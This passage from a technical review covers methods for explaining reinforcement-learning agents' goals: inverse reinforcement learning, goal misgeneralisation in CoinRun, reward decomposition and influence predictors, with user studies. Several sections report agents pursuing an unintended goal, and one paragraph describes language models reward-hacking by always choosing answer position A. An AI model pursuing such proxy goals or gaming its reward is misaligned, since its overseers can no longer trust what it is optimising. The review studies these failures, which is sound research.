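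Gathering this extra evidence requires training another agent for each new discount factor, because a finished policy was trained for only one. The observer must also know which discount factors the agents used. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined the case where the observer does not know them, using a toy domain with two expert policies. For every pair of discount factors it tried, it found a reward function that reproduced both policies exactly. About 40 per cent of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that if an agent discounts the next step by anything other than γ, its behaviour always fits two reward functions with different optimal policies at γ. The two robots at the fork are an example, since they behave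 identically at 0.9 but take different paths at 0.8.

An observer cannot identify some rewards, however many agents they watch. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which watching two or three experts is enough to identify the reward, but it also gives a negative result for environments with variables that the agent cannot influence. For example, in a task that never ends, a bonus for every rainy hour would not change any decision, because no decision affects the rain.

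Retraining a robot to discover its reward function is also somewhat circular, since whoever retrains it must already have that function. These methods are more useful for observing people, animals or other companies' robots. An engineer who has the reward function can see which events earned reward in training, but still needs to find out which features of those events the network learned to respond to.

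### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this problem with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place.

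The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one that earned it reward. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level were still somewhat influenced by it, as they missed it less often than an agent would if it could not see the coin.

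The agent's rewards and behaviour on the training levels were consistent with both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end wall instead, every training transition would have carried the same reward. With the same random seed, PPO would therefore have made the same updates and produced the same network. Two agents with these different goals would also have moved identically on every training level, so inverse reinforcement learning could not have told them apart. A complete training log could not have separated the two goals either, but it would have revealed the ambiguity by showing that the coin was always at the right-hand end.

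What the agent learned therefore depended on which feature its network and training algorithm picked up more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that use simpler features or offer more frequent rewards than the intended goal. In another of their games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

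When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, agents missed it far less often. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned different rewards in those levels, so the training data now distinguished between the two goals, which it had not done before.

The policy and the value network shared most of their layers, but the policy had learned to move right, while the value network had learned to assign high values to positions near the end wall. Langosco and colleagues compared the value network's estimates on 950 images from various stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. After the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent went through the wall all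 114 times it reached it. Anyone who used the value network to explain the agent's movements would have been wrong about its goal.

"Move right" is itself a reward inferred from behaviour, so it is ambiguous too. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals could explain the agent's behaviour in the first tests, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall. The permeable wall counts against that alternative, but any goal that no test has yet separated from moving right remains possible.

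### Work since CoinRun

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, kept the coin at the end during training but let the agent continue learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward information. They report that it learned to seek the coin. Both remedies show the agent levels where the coin is not at the end, although the second does not indicate whether the coin or the end of the level earns the reward.

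In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how common such situations must be. They call a training level "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible at the wrong goal while doing badly at the right one. Because training never finds a perfect policy, they assume it stops within some margin of the best expected return, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that margin, an agent that pursues only the wrong goal can still fall within it. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so experiments are needed to find out when it does.

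In one grid world, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A second game, based on keys and chests, needed a similar share of levels that broke the usual pattern, while a third, in which the cheese usually lay on a dish, needed about 1 per cent. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

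Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested alternative methods that replay the levels with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between an agent's return and the best return possible on that level. For a mouse that ignores cheese, these are the levels with the cheese away from the corner. In theory, an agent that keeps its worst-case regret small cannot misgeneralise within the range of levels considered. In the corner maze, all of these methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which could calculate the best possible return exactly, succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

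The best return can rarely be calculated outside toy problems. When the same method had to estimate it from experience, the method did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. Replaying levels also doesn't help if none of them is a distinguishing level, unless the method can edit levels to create one. The designers must also be able to reward the right goal correctly on these unusual levels.

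Two papers extend the problem beyond games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines "goal-environment ambiguity", in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere, and proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that misgeneralises. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a version of CoinRun for language models. The correct answer to every training question was in position A, so choosing A was always rewarded, and the models learned to pursue the position. Their behaviour also shifted on kinds of data they had never trained on.

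In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history to predict what it will pursue. They used PPO to train 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained many of the agents on a second object. They tested every agent in 276 new settings, each with a different pair of objects, and counted how often it reached each object first over 100 episodes.

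The agents' preferences were orderly enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted, for about 90 per cent of pairs held back from the fitting, which object an agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze, where agents trained to find a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Both groups used convolutional networks and PPO, so shape does not always outweigh colour, even for similar agents.

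The agent also kept preferences from its first goal object after training on the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, describes an agent with ten numbers, *w*, instead of its network's 4.8 million parameters. The value of an object with features φ is

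v = φ · Sw

The matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The method simulates each training stage by adjusting *w* to make the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal. With a single S for all agents, it predicted preferences better than any of the simpler models that Brown and Young tried. It also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

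These results come from one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single random seed per agent. The method also needs the list of objects that each agent trained on, which someone with only the finished agent doesn't have. Watching the agent in its last training maze would show it reaching the right object, but not whether it was following the colour, the shape or a preference left over from an earlier goal.

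## Splitting the value by source of reward

Engineers who are about to train an agent can keep its sources of reward separate from the start instead of inferring its rewards afterwards. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each source, and these add up to the total Q-value. The agent still acts on the total, but anyone can see how much each source contributed. At the fork, the short route's 4.86 splits into 6.48 from the goal and −1.62 from the stairs. In the building without stairs, all 4.86 comes from the goal, so the separate values distinguish the two buildings even though the totals are the same.

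### One Q-value per source

The method needs a reward in the form of a vector, with one entry for each source. For the robot, the vector is (10, 0) when it reaches the goal, (0, −10) when it falls down the stairs and (0, 0) on every other step. The agent keeps one Q-function, Q_c, for each source *c*. After each transition, it finds the action with the highest total in the next state:

a⁺ = the action a′ that maximises Σ Q_c(s′, a′)

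It then uses that one action to update every component:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

If the episode has ended, there is no next action and the term with γ drops out. In the last cell of the short route, the true components are 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the goal and 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for the stairs. With α = 0.1, a fall changes them to 7.2 and −2.8, while reaching the goal changes them to 8.2 and −1.8. The totals are 4.4 and 6.4, as in ordinary Q-learning, but the penalty from the fall is now recorded separately in the stairs component.

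The totals match because the update is linear. Summing the rule over all sources gives the ordinary Q-learning update, since the r_c add up to the full reward *r* and the Q_c(s′, a⁺) add up to the highest total in the next state. The final values also add up, because each component is an expected sum of discounted rewards from one source, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, provided that they all refer to the same policy.

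Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues named this method decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), and adapted it from an earlier algorithm for teams of agents. They proved that with a table of values, the total converges to the optimal Q-value and each component to its correct share, under the usual Q-learning conditions that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Standard proofs cover the total but not the components, because the components' targets depend on which action has the highest total, and that action may keep changing early in training. If there is more than one optimal policy, their totals are equal but their components can differ, so the split depends on how the agent breaks ties.

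### When each part follows its own best action

Researchers originally split rewards for purposes other than explanation. Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied rewards that divide among several agents, each of which learns its own Q-function for the policy that all of them share. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to speed up learning. Their method, HRA, also adds up the components to choose an action, but it updates each component as if the agent cared about that source alone:

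Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Each component may now assume a different next action, although the agent can take only one. The sum of the separate maximums is never lower than the maximum of the sum, so the totals tend to be too high. The effect on the robot is drastic:

| State and action | drQ: goal + stairs | HRA: goal + stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fork, short route | 6.48 − 1.62 = 4.86 | 6.48 + 0 = 6.48 |
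| Fork, long route | 5.90 + 0 = 5.90 | 5.90 + 0 = 5.90 |
| First short cell, go on | 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4 | 7.2 + 0 = 7.2 |
| First short cell, turn back | 5.31 + 0 = 5.31 | 5.83 + 0 = 5.83 |
| Last short cell, go on | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Last short cell, turn back | 6.48 − 1.62 = 4.86 | 6.48 + 0 = 6.48 |

HRA computes the goal component as if the robot will walk on to the goal, and the stairs component as if it will turn back before the last step. The robot therefore enters the short route. In the last cell it turns back, because turning back is valued at 6.48 and going on at 6. In the cell before, it goes forward again, because going on is valued at 7.2 and turning back at 5.83. It moves between these two cells forever and earns no reward.

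Juozapaitis and colleagues observed the same behaviour in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, gold bars and treasure. Their HRA agent stayed directly below the treasure, repeatedly walking into a wall. Its gold component predicted that the agent could still collect some gold after hitting the wall, whereas taking the treasure would end the episode. The grid was small enough to solve exactly, so they could also compare the learned components with the true ones for each agent's policy. The average error fell to nearly zero for a neural-network version of drQ but stayed large for HRA.

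van Seijen and colleagues had pointed out themselves that HRA's total generally differs from the optimal Q-value. They accepted this in exchange for components that are easier to learn, and HRA went on to beat human scores in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They also tried a version in which every component predicts the rewards of an agent that moves at random. Its parts do add up correctly, because they all refer to the same policy, even though it is a useless one. In a task where the agent collects fruit on a grid, choosing the action with the highest of these totals worked better than standard HRA.

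A third update rule, SARSA, uses the action that the agent actually takes next, including random exploratory moves. The components add up to the total value, but they describe the agent while it is exploring. At the fork, SARSA would give the long route a slightly negative stairs component, because an exploring robot sometimes wanders back and falls. The trained robot no longer explores, so it never does this. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing exploration doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions that the agent rejects.

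### Reward differences and sufficient reasons

Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, had already used separate reward types to explain learned decisions in 2018. Juozapaitis and colleagues turned the components into a contrastive explanation, an answer to "why this action and not that one?". Their reward difference explanation subtracts the components of the rejected action, a₂, from those of the chosen action, a₁:

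Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

For the long route against the short one, this gives:

Δ(goal) = 5.90 − 6.48 = −0.58

Δ(stairs) = 0 − (−1.62) = +1.62

The value from the goal is 0.58 higher for the short route, and the value from the stairs is 1.62 higher for the long route, so the long route's total is 1.04 higher. Someone who expected the robot to take the short route can now see that it didn't because of the stairs, which they couldn't tell from the two Q-values alone.

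When there are many sources, a full list of differences is hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to two sets of reasons. The positive set, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages whose total outweighs all the disadvantages of the chosen action. At the fork, the long route's disadvantages total 0.58. Its advantage on stairs is larger than that, so the stairs alone are a sufficient reason to choose it.

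The negative set, MSX⁻, shows why every reason in the positive set, MSX⁺, is necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest reason. At the fork, the stairs are the only reason in MSX⁺, so that sum is zero and the goal's disadvantage of 0.58 exceeds it. MSX⁻ therefore contains the goal, and the explanation reads "the stairs, despite the goal".

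An explanation with only two reward sources cannot be shortened, so this example uses an action with five differences: +1.0, +0.8, +0.2, −1.2 and −0.3. The disadvantages total 1.5. No single advantage outweighs them, but 1.0 and 0.8 together do. Without the 0.8, only 1.0 would remain, and the disadvantage of 1.2 alone exceeds that. The explanation therefore keeps three of the five differences: +1.0, +0.8 and −1.2.

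The components can also be used to calculate how far a reward would have to change before the robot chose differently. Multiplying the stairs penalty by *w* makes the short route worth 6.48 − 1.62*w*, which equals 5.90 at *w* = 0.355. This is the threshold of 3.55 points that could not be seen in the greedy policy. The calculation can be wrong for larger penalties because it assumes that the robot's later behaviour stays the same. For example, doubling the penalty gives 6.48 − 3.24 = 3.24 for the short route, but a robot retrained with that penalty would turn back after one step, which makes the route worth 4.78.

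### Finding faults in agents

Engineers can use the same numbers to check whether an agent has learned for the right reasons. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents on Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. They split the reward into terms for crashing, landing and two kinds of fuel use, plus four shaping rewards, such as one for low velocity. Close to the pad, where the crash penalty ought to matter most, the sufficient reasons for firing the main engine were the shaping rewards for velocity and distance. The same was true of most other decisions they examined, even though the agents landed safely.

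Potential-based shaping would not have produced this result, because it cancels out of every reward difference. Either the lander's shaping rewards were not exactly potential-based, or the learned values were inaccurate.

A second fault appeared in the HRA version of the lander, where some sources that could only give penalties had huge positive Q-values. The researchers traced these to Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting network weights, which had produced small positive errors early in training that each later update enlarged. Splitting the value by source made the fault visible, because a source that only gives penalties should never have a positive value. A positive total would have looked normal, since a landing earns a large reward.

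*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended decomposition to actor-critic agents, whose value estimate is called the critic. Its method, SAC-D, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm suited to continuous actions such as engine thrust. SAC-D gives the critic one output per source of reward and trains the policy on the sum.

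A straightforward implementation performed significantly worse than SAC. One cause resembles the flaw in HRA. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value, but taking the lower estimate separately for each source makes the total too low. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all the components from whichever critic had the lower total. They also used a training method that keeps progress on one source from undoing progress on another. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC overall on eight simulated control tasks.

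A source of reward can contribute a lot to an action's value without affecting the agent's choice. MacGlashan and colleagues define a source's influence as how much the preferred action would change without that source. They estimate this from a single step of policy improvement because retraining the agent without each source would take too much computation. A source that adds 100 points to every action has no influence. At the fork, the robot would switch to the short route if the stairs were removed, but it would stay on the long route if the goal were removed, because the long route would be worth 0 and the short one −1.62. Only the stairs influence the choice, although the goal contributes more to the value of both routes.

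MacGlashan and colleagues used these tools to identify agents that lacked necessary information about the state, critics that predicted values badly and reward components that discouraged exploration. They addressed the last problem by gradually increasing the influence of those components on the policy. In an actor-critic agent, though, the value components describe what the critic learned, and the policy may have learned something else, as it did in CoinRun.

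### Tests with users

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether decomposition also helps people with no training in AI. The 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each decision. They predicted the agent's choice at 14 decision points, and after each prediction they saw what it did. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

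One group saw only the game. Another also saw reward bars, which split each action's value among six sources of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the network's output, and a fourth saw both. Only the group with both described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen bars outscored those who had not (p = 0.012), while the benefit of maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

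The bars also revealed a flaw that was not visible in the agent's play. Even for attacks on enemies, they showed heavy expected penalties for harming friendly units, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had an alternative. Anderson and colleagues had trained the agent with SARSA, so its values still accounted for random attacks during exploration. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed this "paranoia".

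The accuracy of participants' predictions, however, varied widely between decisions and did not improve with practice. Nobody in the bars-only group correctly predicted a decision that depended on the agent's own health. At three other decisions, participants with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. Some participants complained of too much information, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the combined explanation also demanded disproportionate mental effort.

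In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found a clearer benefit on a narrower task. They trained agents with different priorities, including one driver rewarded most for speed and another rewarded most for keeping to the right-hand lane. Online participants, 127 for the driving game and 159 for Pacman, compared pairs of reward sources and judged which one each agent prioritised. Some saw short videos of the agent, while others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers chose the moments shown either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects states where the choice of action matters most.

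Bars significantly improved accuracy in both games, whereas HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman. Participants still struggled with hard cases. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants with both bars and HIGHLIGHTS scored 55 per cent, and those with only random videos scored 18 per cent. The bars did not make participants more confident or satisfied than HIGHLIGHTS videos did, so asking people whether an explanation helped would not have revealed the improvement.

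The task favoured the method, since the bars display almost exactly what the participants had to rank. Septon and colleagues concede that decomposition may have been "too suited for our experimental task". For Pacman, they also determined the correct answers partly by inspecting the agents' Q-values, the same kind of evidence that the bars provide. Their agents used HRA's update, so the bars may not match the rewards the agents would go on to receive. The study shows that people can read priorities from the bars, but it does not show that the bars were faithful.

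### Letting a language model name the parts

Many reward functions already consist of separate terms in a computer program, but someone has to find and label them. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do this. The system answers plain-English questions about a trained agent by passing them between five copies of GPT-4.1, each with different instructions. When a user asks what the agent is trying to achieve, one copy, the "coder", rewrites the reward function's Python code to return several named rewards instead of one.

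The system runs the trained policy in a simulator from the current state and plots each part of the reward at every step. It does not learn a Q-value for each part, so engineers can apply it without retraining. The demonstration used an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. Its reward function penalises the error in each tank and sudden changes in pumping, so it splits naturally into three parts. At one point the plot showed that a large error in the second tank accounted for most of the penalty, and that this error then shrank fastest.

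A simulation can differ from what the agent learned to expect, as it did for the robot that had ten lucky runs on the short route. That robot's learned stairs component would be zero, which an engineer who knew about the stairs would immediately recognize as an error. TalkToAgent would show only the falls in the simulator.

The checks on the rewritten code are limited. If the code crashes, a "debugger" suggests a correction and the coder tries again, up to a set limit. An "evaluator" then reviews the result, but its published instructions cover only alternative policies that users ask about, not rewards. The accuracy figures don't cover rewards either. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation for about 97 per cent of 90 test questions, and a separate experiment measured how reliably the system wrote alternative policies.

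Kim and colleagues do not report testing whether the new parts add up to the original reward. If the coder forgot to multiply one tank's error by 100, as the original function does, the program would still run without an error, and the plot would understate that tank's contribution. Running both versions of the reward function on the same few thousand transitions and comparing the totals would catch this mistake, but not two swapped labels, because swapping labels leaves the total unchanged.

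### What the parts leave out

The choice of sources affects the explanation, whether a person or a language model makes it. As van Seijen and colleagues note, a reward function has infinitely many decompositions. Suppose the designers divide the stairs penalty equally among blocked stairs, damage and repairs. Each part then favours the long route by 0.54, so it takes two of them to outweigh the goal's 0.58. All pairs are equally good, and the definition of a minimal sufficient explanation breaks such ties alphabetically, so the robot's explanation would omit repairs.

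Decomposition also can't separate motives that earn the same reward. CoinRun has only one source of reward, the coin, so the single component equals the total value whether the agent is heading for the coin or for the end of the level.

Explanations get longer as the number of reward sources grows. The interface in Anderson and colleagues' experiment needed 24 bars for each decision, six for each of four actions, and Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had more than ten types. Minimal sufficient explanations shorten the list for one pair of actions, but the user still has to choose the pair. Saulières describes an approach by Rietz and colleagues (2023) that divides the task as well as the reward. A high-level policy selects subtasks and low-level policies carry them out, so users can get explanations at both levels. Alabdulkarim and colleagues'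 influence predictors still use one model per reward source, but the models' outputs don't have to add up to the Q-value.

A component shows what kind of reward the agent expects, but not where or when it will come, or how likely it is. The stairs component of −1.62 reflects a 20 per cent chance of falling on the third step, but a 16.2 per cent chance on the first step would give the same number. The goal component can also mislead readers about which route is more reliable. The robot reaches the goal on every long run and on only four short runs in five, but the short route has the higher goal component, 6.48 against 5.90, because the reward comes three steps sooner. A visual counterfactual, which shows a simulation of the route the robot rejected, would make the difference in timing obvious.

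## Influence predictors trained beside the policy

Reward decomposition changes how the agent learns, which can make it perform worse. Alabdulkarim and colleagues instead train a separate model, called an influence predictor, alongside the agent for each reward source. Each predictor estimates how strongly its source affects the agent in each state. The agent never receives the predictors' outputs, so it explores and learns exactly as it would without them. It can use any learning algorithm, as long as the engineers can observe its transitions during training and identify the source of each reward.

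### How the predictors learn

The predictor for source *c* learns a value U_c(s, a) for each state and action, using a modified Bellman equation:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward that source *c* gives on that step. During training, the program copies each of the agent's transitions into a separate buffer for every source. In the buffer for source *c*, it replaces the reward with its absolute value if the reward came from *c*, and with zero otherwise. Each predictor learns from its own buffer, and the agent learns from the original transitions.

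When the robot falls from the last cell of the short route, the stairs buffer receives a reward of 10 and the goal buffer receives 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stairs influence of that step rises from its true value of 2 to 2.8, and the goal influence drops from 8 to 7.2.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues use the absolute value to measure the strength of an influence, whether it attracts or repels the agent. This also preserves the influence of the stairs, which would be zero everywhere except at the last step if the penalty stayed at −10, as it was in HRA. When the penalty becomes +10, the maximum comes from the action that leads to the stairs, so their influence spreads backwards, from 2 in the last cell to 1.8 in the cell before it and 1.62 at the fork.

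As a result, each predictor's values describe an agent that seeks only that predictor's source. The stairs predictor, for example, is accurate for a robot that is trying to fall downstairs. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this way of learning "egocentric" and drQ's way "empathic". Influence predictors never choose the robot's actions, so they can't trap it between two cells as HRA's egocentric values did, but they can still misrepresent the reasons for its actions.

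### From two trajectories to a sentence

A user who expected a different action can ask why the agent didn't take it. The system simulates the rest of the episode under the agent's policy, then simulates it again from the same point, this time forcing the user's action before letting the policy continue. This requires a simulator or a sufficiently accurate learned model of the environment.

The user can also force a whole sequence of actions, which matters when the policy would reverse a single forced action. For example, a robot trained with a stairs penalty of 12 would turn back right after one forced step along the short route. The two trajectories would then differ by a single cell, and neither would go near the stairs.

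The designers turn the influences into English by writing a reward function that returns a phrase as well as a number, such as "fall down stairs" with a reward of −1. Templates then produce one of two kinds of explanation.

An aggregated explanation compares whole trajectories. For each source, the system takes the highest influence across all actions in each state and averages these values over the trajectory. It assigns the source to the trajectory with the higher average, or leaves it out if the two trajectories' averages are similar. One example reads: "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

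A local explanation, which covers only the action in question and the five steps after it, suits environments with many reward sources. The system finds the most influential source in each of these states and makes one list for the agent's choice and another for the user's. If the two lists are the same, it uses the three sources with the highest average influence instead. An example from a game begins: "Jade needed wood and chose to get it from the sparse forest." The rest lists what Jade, the agent, would prioritise next (a table, a stone pickaxe and stones) and what it would have had to think about in the dense forest (a wooden pickaxe, its health and zombies).

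The stairs predictor gives 1.8 and 2 in the two cells of the short route, however the simulated run ends. The system could instead add up the rewards from each source along the two trajectories it already simulates, much as Kim and colleagues' TalkToAgent can compare the decomposed rewards of the agent's trajectory with those of an alternative. However, four out of five simulated runs along the short route end at the goal, so their rewards would show no sign of the stairs. A user would need to simulate the route many times to see the risk.

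### The fork again

Alabdulkarim and colleagues test whether the predictors represent the agent faithfully by combining them into a single score for each action. They add the influences of the positive sources, subtract those of the negative ones and check whether the agent takes the action with the highest result. At the fork, this gives the wrong answer:

| Action at the fork | Goal influence | Stairs influence | Goal minus stairs | Robot's Q-value |
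|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6.48 | 1.62 | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Long route | 5.90 | 1.31 | 4.59 | 5.90 |

On the short route, an agent seeking the goal and an agent seeking the stairs would both walk straight on, as the trained robot would, so the score equals the Q-value. After one step along the long route, however, an agent seeking the stairs would go back to the fork and take the short route. The detour adds two steps, so the long route has a stairs influence of 0.9² × 1.62 = 1.31. The trained robot never makes this detour, so its real expected penalty from the stairs on the long route is zero.

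If the predictors and the agent use the same discount factor, a source's influence is at least the amount of reward or penalty the agent expects from it. The influence can be much larger wherever an agent pursuing only that source would leave the real agent's path. A stairs influence of 1.31 is better understood as a measure of how easily the robot could still reach the stairs.

The robot can stand in eight cells. The predictors' score gives the same action as the robot in seven of them (87.5 per cent) but the wrong action at the fork, which is the only junction and the place where someone is most likely to ask for an explanation. Counting the stairs influence twice would correct the error, since the long route would then score 3.28 and the short one 3.24. Any weight on the stairs influence between 1.87 and 4 gives the right action in all eight cells, but nothing in the reward function indicates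 that the weight should be above 1.

The aggregated explanation does better with the stairs. Their average influence is 1.81 along the short route and 1.27 along the long one, so the template would correctly report that the long route feels safer. The goal's average influence is 7.23 along the short route and 7.91 along the long one, so the system could add that the long route is also better for reaching the goal. Reward decomposition gave the opposite result for the goal, which contributes 0.58 more to the short route. The goal's average influence is higher along the long route because that route has more cells close to a certain reward, and the average doesn't account for how long the robot takes to get there.

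### Agreement in MiniGrid

The first experiment used MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent had to reach a green square in a room of coloured shapes and avoid the one kind that was dangerous. Reaching the square earned a reward of up to 1, which shrank with the number of steps taken, and touching a dangerous shape earned −1. Either event ended the episode. Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained the agent with PPO and gave it two deep Q-networks as predictors, one for the goal and one for the danger.

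The combined score picked the agent's action 72 per cent of the time, and a classifier trained to predict the action from the influences reached 76 per cent. This fits the fork example, where a different weighting of the same influences would have given the right answer, but the experiment doesn't establish why the classifier did better. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues counted only states with an influence of at least 0.1, which covered at least 20 per cent of the environment, the combined score agreed with the agent 83 per cent of the time. Agreement rose above 90 per cent with higher thresholds, and they conclude that the predictors are most faithful when decisions matter most.

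The appendices suggest a less favourable interpretation, that the influence threshold selects states close to the goal or a dangerous shape, where the right action is often obvious. The agent's discount factor was 0.99 and the predictors' was 0.5, so a reward of 1 on the tenth step counts as 0.91 for the agent but only 0.002 for the predictors. An influence can therefore exceed the threshold of 0.1 only if the reward is at most about four steps away. The goal predictor alone predicted the agent's action with 100 per cent precision when its influence was at least 0.2, which means the goal was within about three steps.

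The mismatch can also cause errors by itself. If the robot at the fork and both its predictors used a discount factor of 0.99, the combined score would match the robot's choice in all eight cells. If the predictors used 0.5 instead, the score would be wrong in four of them, including the fork. It is unknown how many of the disagreements in MiniGrid have this cause, but retraining the predictors with the agent's discount factor would be an easy way to find out.

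Alabdulkarim and colleagues attribute errors partly to a lack of data, because the agent rarely visits states that don't matter for reaching the goal. A predictor can't make the agent try the actions that look best for the predictor's own source. The buffers also held only 50,000 transitions, about 4 per cent of the agent's 1.2 million training steps. By the end of training, they contained only recent experience from a fairly competent agent, so anything the predictors retained from its early accidents was in their weights.

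### The MiniGrid user study

Alabdulkarim and colleagues then recruited 81 people online to test whether the explanations help users predict what the agent will do. Participants watched three episodes and guessed in each whether the agent would go up or down. The first guess was always wrong, because the researchers decided which shapes were dangerous only after the participant chose. The same shapes stayed dangerous in the next two episodes, so participants could improve if they worked out what the agent was avoiding.

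After each guess, everyone saw the correct answer. One group also received an aggregated explanation. Another saw a heatmap of the agent's highest value in each cell, and a third saw the average Q-value along each path, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. The fourth group received no explanation.

| Explanation | Second episode correct | Third episode correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
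| Influence predictors | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Heatmap | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

The paper reports only the difference between the first and last rows as significant (p < 0.05), but the statistic it gives does not support this. The journal version prints χ² = 4.404 with three degrees of freedom, which is below the 7.815 required for significance at the 0.05 level (*Critical Values for Chi-Square (Table)*). It would be significant with one degree of freedom, where the threshold is 3.841.

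The percentages imply that 18 of 21 people with influence explanations got both answers right, compared with 14 of 21 with Q-values, 12 of 19 with heatmaps and 11 of 20 with no explanation. On these counts, a Wald test (a standard test for logistic regression) for any difference among the four groups gives exactly 4.404, with three degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.22. Comparing only the influence and no-explanation groups gives 4.28, with one degree of freedom and a p-value of about 0.04. That difference is statistically significant if it is the only comparison, but not after a standard correction for comparing the influence group with the three others.

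Participants' opinions differed more clearly. On a five-point scale, they rated the influence explanations 4.38 for understandability, compared with 3.28 for Q-values and 3.0 for heatmaps. The influence explanations had the highest average rating on every quality except trust. In written comments, 81 per cent of the influence group described the explanations as useful, compared with 48 per cent of the Q-value group and 32 per cent of the heatmap group.

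The task also favoured the influence explanations. Participants mainly needed to know which shapes were dangerous, and these explanations named them ("the dangerous blue obstacles"), while the heatmaps and Q-values did not. A sentence written by hand from the reward function would have given the same clue. The result is evidence that people benefit from knowing the source of a penalty, but showing that they benefit from the predictors would require a comparison with such a sentence.

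### Fifteen predictors in Crafter

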